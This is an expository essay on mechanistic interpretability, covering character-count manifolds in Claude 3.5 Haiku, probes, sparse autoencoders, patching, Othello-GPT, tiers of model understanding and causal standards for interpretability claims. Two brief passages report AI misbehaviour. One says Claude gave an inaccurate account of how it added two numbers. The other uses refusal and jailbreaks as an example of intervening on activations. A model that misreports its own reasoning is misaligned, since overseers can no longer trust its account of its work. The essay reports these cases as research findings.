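# Levels of mechanistic understanding in neural networks, and what shared geometry across tasks can show

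## Reading a network's activations, and the two questions about understanding

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks work inside. Engineers decide how a network learns, but they don't write the solution it ends up with, so researchers have to recover that solution by measuring and changing the network's internal numbers. Most findings come from one model doing one narrow task, such as a language model keeping track of the length of a line of text.

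We usually don't know whether such a finding holds anywhere else. Language models seem to arrange some quantities along simple shapes, such as a line or a spiral, in the space of their internal numbers. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (July 2026), Bassi and Tomar call these shapes geometric motifs. They suggest that if several tasks and several network designs use the same motifs, this would be evidence of principled representations rather than ones peculiar to one task or design. A principled representation is, roughly, one that serves a compact general procedure covering many cases. They make this suggestion in one sentence of their review of earlier work, then present their own comparison of three models as bearing directly on it.

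If they are right, someone who has worked out how one model counts characters has a head start on the next model, and perhaps on other kinds of counting. Otherwise, each case may need its own investigation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that even a complete account of one model may not carry over to others, and that an intervention that steers one model may fail on another.

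### What the model has grasped, and what researchers have explained

In this literature, "understanding" can refer to what a model has learned about its subject or to how well researchers have explained the model, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

Suppose a researcher has a pocket calculator and a printed table of sums. The calculator adds any two numbers that fit on its display by a general procedure, adding digits and carrying, but the researcher has never opened the case and cannot say how the wiring does it. The table lists the sum of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999, a million entries. The researcher knows exactly how the table works, since using it only requires finding the row and column and reading off the answer. But the table contains no procedure for adding, and it has no entry for 1,000 + 1. The researcher can therefore explain the table better than the calculator,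 even though the calculator has the better claim to have grasped addition (if one is willing to speak of calculators that way).

The table is a small-scale version of "Blockhead", a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981 that imitates intelligence by looking up every reply in an enormous list. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use Blockhead to describe the deflationary view that language models match surface patterns and grasp nothing beneath them. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the wider dispute over that view to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Beckmann and Queloz propose a three-tier scale of understanding, rising from concepts to facts to principles, and a single model can work at different tiers on different tasks. The scale grades the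 model's own understanding, so a model could reach the top tier even if nobody knew how it worked.

In practice the two questions are hard to separate, because the evidence about what the model understands comes from our explanation of how it works. The calculator and the table give identical answers on sums below 1,000, so testing in that range cannot tell them apart. Barez and colleagues make the same point about networks. Two models with the same behaviour may use radically different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut, so we have to look inside to distinguish them. Any conclusion about what the model has grasped is then only as reliable as the account of its internals, and some philosophers doubt that such accounts are reliable. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that current "under-the-hood" methods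 are too fragile to settle whether language models have anything like beliefs or desires.

The claim about motifs is Bassi and Tomar's own and not part of Beckmann and Queloz's scale, though they cite the scale just before stating it. Beckmann and Queloz tie the top tier to the discovery of circuits, sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, and they contrast a model that has such a procedure with one that has memorised its cases. Bassi and Tomar instead contrast a representation that recurs across tasks and designs with one that does not, so a representation could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

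### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The running example will be an everyday case of this prediction, deciding where to end a line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

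Much of the text that models learn from, such as source code, email archives and court rulings, has lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict such text well, a model has to predict the line breaks. Suppose the maximum is 50 characters and the current line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 with the space before it, so the model should predict a line break. If the next word were "tin", the line would come to 46 and the word would fit. A person can see this at a glance, but the model receives a list of integers, one per token, and has to work out the lengths from what it learned in training.

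Two sorts of number matter inside the model. Its weights stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, and they change with every text. The model begins by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call an embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write it as

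h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream halfway through the layer, once the attention output has gone in. Since the whole thing is a sum, researchers can split it back into the contributions of individual components. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

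"Attn" stands for attention, which carries information from one token position to another. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at each position it can draw on. The more closely the query matches a position's key, the more of that position's value the head adds to the current stream. "MLP" stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block that works on one position at a time. It combines the information already there and adds associated information from its weights. For example, it might add "San Francisco" to a stream containing "Golden Gate Bridge".

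Counting characters requires attention, because the embedding of "called" contains no information about how much of the line came before it. Attention has to bring in the lengths of the earlier tokens from those tokens' positions. Gurnee and colleagues found that many attention heads each contribute part of the final representation.

### A count as a string of points

Now run the model over a large amount of line-wrapped text, and record the residual stream after the second layer at every token. Sort the recordings by character count, meaning the number of characters since the last line break, with the current token included. Then average the recordings for each count:

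μ_c = (1/|S_c|) Σ h_i, summed over all tokens i in S_c

Here S_c is the set of tokens whose count is c, and μ_c is the centroid for that count. Gurnee and colleagues computed a centroid for each count from 1 to 150. Each centroid is a list of numbers, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

Nobody can look at a space like that directly, so researchers use principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Researchers keep the first few directions and drop the rest. For the character count, six directions captured 95% of the variance among the centroids. Plotted along the first three, the centroids trace a curve that looks like a helix, and along the next three they trace a more complicated twist.

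Each point in this string is a centroid, an average over tokens with the same count. Bassi and Tomar, who apply the same procedure to other quantities, caution that a neat arrangement of centroids does not guarantee that individual tokens lie near it. The tokens with a count of 60, for instance, might form two clumps with the centroid in the empty space between them.

### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

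A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes in its activations, in the simplest case as a direction. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, in other languages and in images. The further the activation vector extends along that feature's direction, the more strongly the model represents the bridge as relevant. The linear representation hypothesis is that features in general are directions of this kind. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They allow a feature to be any geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and causally affects how the model handles it.

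The character count needs that wider definition. It is a single quantity, and one number is enough to locate a point on the curve, but the curve bends through six dimensions. Researchers call a smooth curved set like this a manifold.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a variable from activations. They record activations for inputs whose count they already know, fit the probe to some of them, and test it on the rest. Probes are usually linear, meaning they multiply each entry of the activation vector by a learned weight and add up the results. Gurnee and colleagues found that a linear probe after the first layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Despite this score, the centroids show that the counts are not arranged along a straight line. A linear probe can also score well on a helix, because a helix advances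 steadily in one direction while it turns, and the probe can pick out the advance and miss the turning. A high probe score therefore shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not what shape the representation has or whether the model uses it.

Probes also require the researcher to name the variable in advance. Gurnee and colleagues report that they made little progress with probes at first because they were training them for the wrong quantities. They got started by using a method that finds candidate features without labels.

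The standard method of that sort is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It responds to a difficulty that researchers call superposition: a layer appears to hold more features than it has dimensions, by placing them along slightly overlapping directions, so that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is an auxiliary network that converts an activation h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds h from z. In the basic version, training minimises

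‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D is the part that does the rebuilding. The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises activity in z, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

Gurnee and colleagues used a relative of the SAE called a crosscoder, with ten million features, and found ten that track the character count. Each is active over a stretch of the line, such as roughly 35 to 55 characters for one and 45 to 65 for another, and two are active together for most counts. When the researchers rebuilt the centroids from these ten features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the feature directions. The count can therefore be described as a continuous curve or as a chain of overlapping pieces, and the two descriptions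 largely agree.

The pieces are partly a product of the SAE, which is built to find directions. If the model represents something as a curve, the SAE will cut that curve into directions. Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting clutter a "complexity tax" on the interpretation. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge an unsettled dispute over whether SAEs recover a model's own features at all. Some SAE features fail to hold up outside the SAE's training data, and some reflect statistical artefacts.

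### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers use probes, PCA and SAEs to observe the network as it runs. To find out whether a representation affects the network's output, they have to change the representation.

Ablation means removing part of an activation and measuring how much worse the model performs. Gurnee and colleagues took the main directions of the centroid curve and set the residual stream to zero along them in one early layer. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of random directions. Removing the count directions greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. This is good evidence that line-breaking depends on these directions and that little else does. It is not conclusive, because in a crowded space the same directions could also carry other features. Gurnee and colleagues think this is less likely here because the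 count is active on so many tokens.

Activation patching replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another input, or from an average over many inputs. In the running picture, it amounts to lifting a token off one point of the curve and setting it down on another:

a_patched = a_original − μ_original + μ_c

At the end of the aluminum line, where the true count is 42, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the centroid for 42 and added the centroid for a count c, trying a range of values for c. They patched the last two tokens across three neighbouring layers. Changing the activation only within the six-dimensional space of the curve was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

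How much a patching result proves depends on what the experimenters measure afterwards. Bassi and Tomar also swap activations along the main centroid directions, using three directions instead of six, but they measure a probe's accuracy, not the text the model produces. A drop in accuracy shows that those three directions hold the information a linear probe relies on, but not that the model relies on it too. Bassi and Tomar say their experiment leaves that question open.

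Even an intervention that changes the model's output does not fully explain the behaviour. Barez and colleagues rank showing such a change well below identifying the mechanism behind it. Moving a token along the curve establishes that the line break depends on the count. But the model also has to compare the count with the line width, and the remaining space with the length of the next word. To explain those steps, researchers have to describe the circuit that carries them out.

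## Three tiers of understanding in a model: concepts, facts, principles

Beckmann and Queloz make the discovery of a circuit the mark of their top tier of understanding, so describing a circuit also bears on what the model itself has grasped. Their paper, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2026, starts from the premise in epistemology that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. A student who has memorised the date of every battle in a war doesn't understand the war until she sees how one campaign led to the next.

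Philosophers of science have a more demanding version of this idea, in which a good explanation unifies. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) sets out the two classic accounts. Michael Friedman held that an explanation unifies more when its generalisation covers more situations. Philip Kitcher looked instead for the most general pattern of argument shared by explanations of different phenomena.

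Beckmann and Queloz ask what a network must contain to make each kind of connection. Conceptual understanding connects the many appearances of one thing or property, and a network has it when it forms a feature that all those appearances activate. State-of-the-world understanding connects features in ways that reflect how the world happens to be. The network may fix these connections in its weights or keep updating a model of a changing situation. Principled understanding connects facts through a rule that they all follow. Its mechanism is a circuit that computes the right answer for a whole class of inputs, replacing memorised answers.

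### Concepts: the Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature is sensitive to the bridge and activates on oblique references such as "the colored bridge in SF" as well as on the name. A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would do that too, so the researchers also checked that this one was specific. It activated most strongly only when the bridge was present, and responded weakly to similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco.

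Beckmann and Queloz accept that this correlation need not amount to representation, since any system that learns to predict a complicated process will end up with internal variables that correlate with parts of it. They therefore also require the feature to play a causal role. Templeton and colleagues set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude usually answers that it has none, but with the feature amplified, it claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge and described its own towers and cables.

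Amplifying the feature to ten times its maximum activation shows that the direction can drive the output, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strength, since such activations never occur in normal use. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) assesses the case similarly. The combined evidence supports the claim that the model recognises the bridge in the languages and images the researchers tried, but amplification alone does not establish that the model can recognise the bridge in every context or make every inference about it.

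Researchers later found features that respond to even more varied inputs. Tarng and colleagues (2025) describe an "eye" feature that activates on the word for "eye" in several languages, on the colon in a typed smiley face, and on lines of code that a browser renders as an eye.

### Facts: recall from the weights

Beckmann and Queloz put the connection between "cat" and "mammal" in the conceptual tier, because being a mammal is part of what it is to be a cat. They put the connection between the Golden Gate Bridge and San Francisco in the state-of-the-world tier, because the bridge's location is a contingent fact. They acknowledge that philosophers have long disputed how sharp this distinction is, and it may not exist in the network at all. On their account, MLP layers recall both sorts of connection in the same way, so the border between the two tiers depends on what the connection is about,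 not on how the network makes it.

An MLP block takes in a vector h and computes, roughly,

MLP(h) = W_down σ(W_up h)

W_up turns the vector into a longer one, σ suppresses the entries that are too weak, and W_down brings the result back to the size of the residual stream. Suppose one entry of the longer vector is active only when the text is about the bridge. When it is active, W_down adds that entry's column to the stream. In Beckmann and Queloz's illustration, the column might be 0.9 times the "San Francisco" direction, plus 1.0 times "completed in 1937" and 0.8 times "designed by Joseph Strauss". Real features are spread over many entries, but the same arithmetic works on directions. Experiments that intervene on the layers confirm that MLPs do most of this recall, usually at the tokens that name the subject, here the bridge.

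A stored link like this is a kind of lookup, but whereas Blockhead's list of strings needs a separate entry for every wording, a link from the bridge feature works for any wording, language or picture that activates the feature.

Researchers can check whether a model goes through the concept or jumps from the words of the prompt to a likely continuation. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) discuss a medical example from Lindsey and colleagues (2025) in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, the follow-up to their paper on the tiers. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude 3.5 Haiku's leading answer was visual disturbances. Lindsey and colleagues traced the connections between features and found that the symptoms activated features for preeclampsia,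 a disorder of pregnancy, which then activated features for its other symptoms. When they inhibited the preeclampsia features, the leading answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis of a bile-duct problem. Queloz and Beckmann take this as a reason to trust the model on this type of diagnosis but not on others, because the connections are specific to their content.

### Facts that change: Othello-GPT

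The best-known evidence that a neural network can keep a running model of a situation comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, so the list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

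Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small GPT-2-style network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from Othello transcripts, without showing it a board or the rules. Even when they withheld whole branches of the game from training, such as every game that opens with C5 (about a quarter of all possible games), the network still predicted legal moves in those branches. They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. Linear probes did badly, but non-linear probes, which were small two-layer networks, had error rates as low as 1.7%.

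Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptical reading of this result, in which the non-linear probes may have constructed a board that the network itself did not explicitly represent. Similarly, a climate simulation contains no variable for jet streams, yet a classifier given enough information about jet streams could identify them from the simulation's numbers, and nobody would conclude that the simulation understands them.

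Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) weakened this objection by labelling each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. With these labels, 64 linear probes, one per square, were close to perfect. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's, so a network that stores "mine" has stored the colour only in combination with whose turn it is. A linear probe, which just adds up weighted entries, can't separate the two.

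Beckmann and Queloz make three arguments from these experiments that the network represents the board. One is that the network encodes the board linearly, in a simple format that matches the logic of the game, when it could have used a much more complicated one. This answers the comparison with jet streams, but it leaves open whether the network uses the encoding.

Their argument from isomorphism is about geometry. Each probe has a direction in activation space, and when Li and colleagues applied PCA to these directions, the layout resembled the board. Beckmann and Queloz repeated the analysis with linear probes and found a clearer grid, with the directions for neighbouring squares next to each other. They note that they did not test whether the network relies on this layout. They also note that Li and colleagues saw some board structure, though much weaker and more jumbled, when they trained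 control probes on random linear projections of the moves. That control involves no trained network, so part of the pattern may come from the probing method. The states of neighbouring squares tend to be correlated in real games, which may be enough to give their probes similar directions whatever the probes are reading. More generally, if a shape also appears without a trained network, finding it in a network is weak evidence that the network learned it.

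The strongest argument is the one from causal efficacy. Both teams changed the network's internal record of the board, for example by flipping a disc from black to white, and the network then predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board. Wu notes that this worked even for positions that no ordinary game could reach, so the network cannot have memorised them.

But Othello-GPT does not use its internal board representation consistently. Nanda and colleagues found that the network seemed to rely on it less in the last moves of a game, and suggested that simpler rules take less computation once few squares remain. Lin and colleagues (2024) found many such rules, including one that updates particular squares only when a player takes A4 with certain neighbouring squares occupied. They also found "clock neurons" that favour edge squares late in the game.

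Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to larger and more recent language models and found that models with different architectures converged on very similar board representations. This is close to the agreement Bassi and Tomar have in mind, but Beckmann and Queloz count it as support for state-of-the-world understanding. On their scale, several architectures can share a representation that tracks facts without any of them grasping a principle.

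### Principles: what a circuit has to do

Someone who has grasped a principle can handle a new case by recognising that the principle covers it, without depending on the cases they learned it from. Beckmann and Queloz look for the equivalent in a network, a compact circuit that produces the right answers for a whole class of inputs, including inputs absent from training. Their central example is a small transformer that first memorised sums in modular addition (clock arithmetic) and later replaced the memorised answers with such a circuit.

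Generality alone is not enough, as they show with the induction head, a circuit that completes repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains "Michael Jordan" and later "Michael" again. At the first "Jordan", an attention head in an early layer attends to the previous token and marks "Jordan" as the token that came after "Michael". At the second "Michael", a head in a later layer finds the token with that mark and copies it as the prediction. The circuit works just as well for "Marie Curie", or for a string of random tokens that never appeared in training.

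An induction head is compact, generalises to new cases and works regardless of content. But Beckmann and Queloz say it falls short of principled understanding because it does not connect facts. It would continue "Michael Jordan" and a string of gibberish in the same way, and neither contains a truth about the world for it to unify. Beckmann and Queloz call it an important first step and don't say exactly where principled understanding begins. Their verdict still implies that a mechanism can recur across almost any subject matter without being principled in their sense. For larger models, Olsson and colleagues (2022) present mostly behavioural evidence that induction heads help models learn from context.

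Conversely, a circuit that serves only one task can still qualify as principled. The modular addition network only added numbers modulo 113. Beckmann and Queloz count its circuit as principled because it covers every sum within that task, and their argument doesn't depend on whether the network could use it for anything else. Their examples from full-size language models include the line-breaking circuit that Gurnee and colleagues described.

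The range of tasks a circuit handles affects how much we should trust the model. In their follow-up, Queloz and Beckmann cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), who found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition circuit for plain sums and for questions about months and weekdays. Queloz and Beckmann take this to justify trusting the model across all the forms such questions take. Reuse across tasks therefore makes a principled circuit more valuable to us, but a circuit can be principled without it.

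### Crystallised and fluid understanding

A model's weights and circuits stop changing once training ends. Beckmann and Queloz borrow a distinction from psychology to describe the kind of understanding this leaves out. Crystallised understanding means having a principle that the model learned in training. Fluid understanding would mean finding a new principle while the model is running, when it is given an unfamiliar type of problem. The addition circuit is evidence only of crystallised understanding.

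To test for the fluid kind, Beckmann and Queloz use ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet designed for this purpose. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second (for example, that blue pixels fall until they hit a red one) and apply it to a new grid. When they wrote, language models did poorly compared with people. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have since scored much higher on the original puzzles.

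However, a score is evidence about behaviour, and placing a model in one of the tiers requires evidence of a mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz describe no circuit that forms while a model solves a puzzle. Wu adds that some systems for ARC generate many candidate programs, check them against the examples and run the one that fits. The model, the search and the program interpreter all contribute to such a system's success, so that success doesn't show that the model alone can find rules.

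Wu argues more broadly that using a representation and acquiring one are separate abilities. Two systems with the same accurate map and the same method for finding routes will agree on every question about that map. But given reports about a new area, one might be able to build a new map while the other can't, and no test on the old map would reveal this difference. Similarly, the evidence from Othello-GPT supports the claim that the network uses a model of the board, but it doesn't show that the network could work out the rules of another game from examples.

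### The motley mix

Large models run many mechanisms in parallel on a single task, from memorised text through rough rules of thumb to proper circuits. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix". When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is near 92, and another works out from the final digits that it ends in 5. The model needs both to reach 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but not the method it used.

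In that case the mechanisms help each other, but they can also interfere with each other. Kim and colleagues (2025) found a circuit that judges whether a syllogism is valid from its logical form, and it competes with mechanisms that respond to how plausible the content is. The model readily accepts that all apples are fruits, given that all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits. It is less likely to accept that some apples are institutions, given that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions. Both arguments are valid (assuming apples exist), but the second argument's absurd premises activate mechanisms that outweigh the logical circuit.

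Merullo and colleagues (2025) looked for the same mixture across a whole model. They measured how much the model's average error changes when its weights shift slightly. Shifting weights that many different inputs rely on changes the error a lot, while shifting weights that matter only for particular inputs changes it little. Removing the second kind suppressed the model's ability to recite text word for word and answer factual questions from memory, but left its logical reasoning largely intact. This suggests that general machinery and memorised material are partly separable, even though they run side by side.

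### Whether the tiers form a strict order

Beckmann and Queloz describe their tiers as a hierarchy. It is easy to defend the claim that facts depend on concepts, because a network can't link two features it doesn't have. It is harder to defend the claim that principles depend on facts. They define state-of-the-world understanding, the factual tier, in terms of contingent connections, which could have been otherwise, but 55 + 71 could not have had a different answer. On a strict reading, their main example of principled understanding, a network that adds numbers, never had the factual tier. Even if we count sums as facts, the network had largely discarded its memorised sums by the end of training and could produce each one when needed.

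It seems better to treat the tiers as three kinds of achievement, with some dependence between them, than as stages that every model has to pass through in order. One system might keep a map for years without being able to make one, while another makes accurate maps but loses them whenever its memory is cleared. It would be odd to call either system simply more advanced. Wu reaches a similar conclusion about a separate classification of what representational evidence supports.

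In their follow-up, Queloz and Beckmann also rely less on ranking. They still treat features, connections and circuits as the materials of understanding, but now grade a model's understanding by its depth and hold. Depth is how accurate and general the relevant mechanisms are, and hold is how reliably those mechanisms govern the model's behavior.

### When a model has a circuit but doesn't rely on it

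The syllogism case shows why the notion of hold is needed, because the model can give the wrong answer even when the logical circuit exists and is active. Rai and colleagues (2025) found the same thing when models balance parentheses. Unreliable mechanisms outweighed the reliable ones, and amplifying the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

A circuit can also fail to activate, or activate but receive poor information about the current case. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on the turns of Manhattan taxi rides. It almost always produced legal turns, but some of its routes implied impossible streets, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers forced detours. They concluded that it was very far from recovering the real street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), however, report recovering an accurate map from the model's activations.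 They attribute the failures to the mechanism that locates the taxi on the map, whose signal was too weak on rides unlike those in training. Queloz and Beckmann add that a model that must answer at once, without intermediate steps, may not have enough computation to use what it has learned.

A model may still understand something when a known circuit is inactive, since another circuit may have taken over. Chen and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could sustain a task with everything else switched off, then repeated the search while penalising any reuse of connections. Over twenty searches, they found multiple circuits with little overlap. A geometric motif found in one circuit may therefore belong to only one of several ways the model can do the task.

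In response, Queloz and Beckmann now define understanding in terms of "sound circuitry". Circuitry is sound, for a given task and range of cases, to the extent that its internal states match the relevant structure of the subject, the match is not accidental, and its computation uses the match. A model understands what it is doing in a particular case when the case correctly activates sound circuitry and that circuitry controls the output. Several mechanisms working together can qualify, so the two rough pathways for 36 + 59, which looked like a bag of tricks in the earlier paper, may count as understanding when their combination is reliable.

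A geometric motif alone is not enough to meet this definition. A curve of centroids may closely match the structure of a variable, but researchers still have to show that the model uses the curve in its computation and that the result reaches the output. Few studies have done this in large models. Queloz and Beckmann concede that most of their evidence comes from relatively small ones, and they use it mainly to show that transformers can form such mechanisms.

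### Objections from philosophers

Queloz and Beckmann use what they call the reintroduction argument against deflationists, who hold that a language model is a mathematical function from text to probabilities and that talk of understanding adds nothing. A doctor deciding whether to trust a model's unusual diagnosis needs to know whether the model's patterns follow the causes of the disease. It doesn't help her to hear that the model matches patterns, because that is true of its good and bad diagnoses alike. Its score on a medical benchmark is not enough either, because a model can score well by using shortcuts, and this case may be unlike those in the benchmark. Once she distinguishes patterns that follow the causes from patterns that don't, they argue, she has brought back the concept of understanding under another name.

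The argument is persuasive that the doctor needs some distinction of this kind, but it doesn't show that any particular model qualifies as understanding. A deflationist could also accept the distinction and still refuse to use the word "understanding", because it carries expectations from human minds that models don't meet. Queloz and Beckmann agree about those expectations. We reasonably expect a person who can explain a rule to be able to follow it, but GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a poem that tried to rhyme "soft" with "out", and then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. Queloz and Beckmann propose changing the concept so that it no longer carries these expectations. Their remaining disagreement with a careful deflationist may then be mostly about vocabulary.

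Friedman and Duede object to the method because they consider the internal evidence too fragile, and they want interpretability to rest on behaviour. The rhyming example suggests that behaviour is fragile evidence too. When a model fails to rhyme, we can't tell from its behaviour whether it lacks the machinery or has it and fails to use it. Success can be equally misleading. Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to tell positive from negative film reviews. It did so reliably, but by using actors' names that were associated with good or bad reviews in the training data. Swapping the name often flipped the classification. The experiment needed both kinds of evidence, since the internal analysis located the shortcut and the change in behaviour confirmed it.

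Other critics accept that models have internal structure but doubt that it amounts to much understanding. According to Wu, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue that a model can track states and transitions and still miss the insight that explains them. This is compatible with the tiers, which treat tracking a board and grasping a principle as separate achievements. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) argues that deep learning often falls short of the scientific ideal of covering many phenomena with a few reusable principles. Queloz and Beckmann reject Freeborn's description of this understanding as "fractured", because the word implies that something whole has broken. In their view, overlapping mechanisms can make a model faster and more robust. The tiers describe what a unified mechanism would look like in a model, but they don't answer Freeborn's questions about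 why fragmented understanding is so common and when, if ever, real unification replaces it.

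## Scales for what researchers may claim about a network

Researchers must make claims about a model's internals to place it in one of the three tiers, for example that a certain direction represents the character count. Several groups have proposed scales for such claims, and a claim can do well on one scale and badly on another. Some scales grade the evidence behind a claim, while others sort the descriptions researchers give or score how well an explanation fits the network.

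### Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into a ladder of three rungs. On the associational rung, researchers ask whether two things go together. On the interventional rung, they ask whether changing one thing changes the other. On the counterfactual rung, they ask whether changing one thing would have changed the other in a particular case, given what actually happened. Evidence from one rung isn't enough to support a claim on a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to neural networks in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*.

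Their running example is refusal, when a language model declines a harmful request. Researchers record the activations h on prompts that the model refused (y = 1) and prompts that it answered (y = 0). The associational question is whether h helps to predict refusal:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, researchers may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and whether the model refuses.

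For the interventional question, they replace h with a chosen value h̃, let the rest of the network run, and compare

p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y)

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter set. If refusals become more common, researchers may say that intervening here changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They still can't say that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

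The counterfactual question concerns one prompt x₀ that did jailbreak the model. Researchers look for a value h̃ that would have made the model refuse that prompt:

y_{h←h̃}(x₀) = refusal

A counterfactual claim covers only one run of the network, so ranking higher on the scale doesn't make a claim broader. Researchers could establish a counterfactual about one line of text and learn nothing about a second task.

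By this standard, the linear probe that reads the character count gives associational evidence, and moving a token along the curve of centroids gives interventional evidence. Elazar and colleagues (2021) showed why the difference matters by removing linguistic properties from the activations of BERT, an older language model, and measuring how much worse it then predicted words. According to Joshi and colleagues, they found no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how important that property was to the model's task.

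### Identifiability

Evidence on the right rung may still fit several answers. Joshi and colleagues use three terms from statistics for this problem. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question, such as the change in the refusal rate when researchers set h to h̃. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available tests can't tell apart. The evidence identifies the estimand if every hypothesis that fits the evidence gives the estimand the same value. McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, applies the same condition to the mechanisms that scientists infer from data.

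A new kind of experiment on a network can distinguish between hypotheses that the old kind could not, however often it was repeated. Suppose one of two iron filings is magnetised. Nobody can tell which by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, no matter how many times they try, but they can tell immediately by testing the filings with a magnet.

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error can't show whether one entry in its encoded list stands for speech and another for music, or whether each is a blend of the two. Applying any invertible transformation to the list leaves the error unchanged, provided the decoder reverses the transformation first. The sparsity penalty rules out many blends, but several sparse solutions may still score about equally well.

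Researchers can narrow down which concepts a network represents by using data in which the concepts vary separately. If the sentiment and topic of a text always change together, researchers can't separate them using that data. Joshi and colleagues (2025) built an autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in several concepts. They proved that it recovers the concepts, up to their order and scale, if the differences are varied enough. Researchers would still have to intervene on the model to learn whether it computes with those concepts, because the proof covers only what the autoencoder recovers.

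An experiment can show that a six-dimensional subspace carries the count without identifying six particular axes, because any rotated set of axes would describe the same subspace equally well. Researchers need further evidence to give a single axis a meaning.

Circuits may not be unique either. Ablation can provide interventional evidence that a circuit affects a behaviour, but calling it "the circuit" implies that no other would do. That is a risky claim, because Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 and found multiple circuits with little overlap.

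### Whether rerunning a network gives a counterfactual

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that a network is a deterministic function whose internal values researchers can read exactly, change at any point and reproduce perfectly. Researchers can therefore rerun the same case with and without a change, whereas a doctor cannot give a patient a drug, rewind, and withhold it. This suggests an objection to the view that counterfactuals are out of reach.

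A model completes the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher then reruns the prompt, but replaces the activation at layer 5 with the one from "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Rome", a rerun seems to be enough to learn a counterfactual, namely what the model would have answered to the same prompt had that activation been different.

Joshi and colleagues discuss the same example and disagree. On Pearl's account, answering a counterfactual takes three steps: inferring from what happened the background factors that explain this particular run, changing the variable, and working out the result with those background factors held fixed. Patching performs the second step, but Joshi and colleagues argue that the other two require a structural causal model, an account of how the hidden variables interact. They conclude that most interpretability claims called "counterfactual"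 are interventional.

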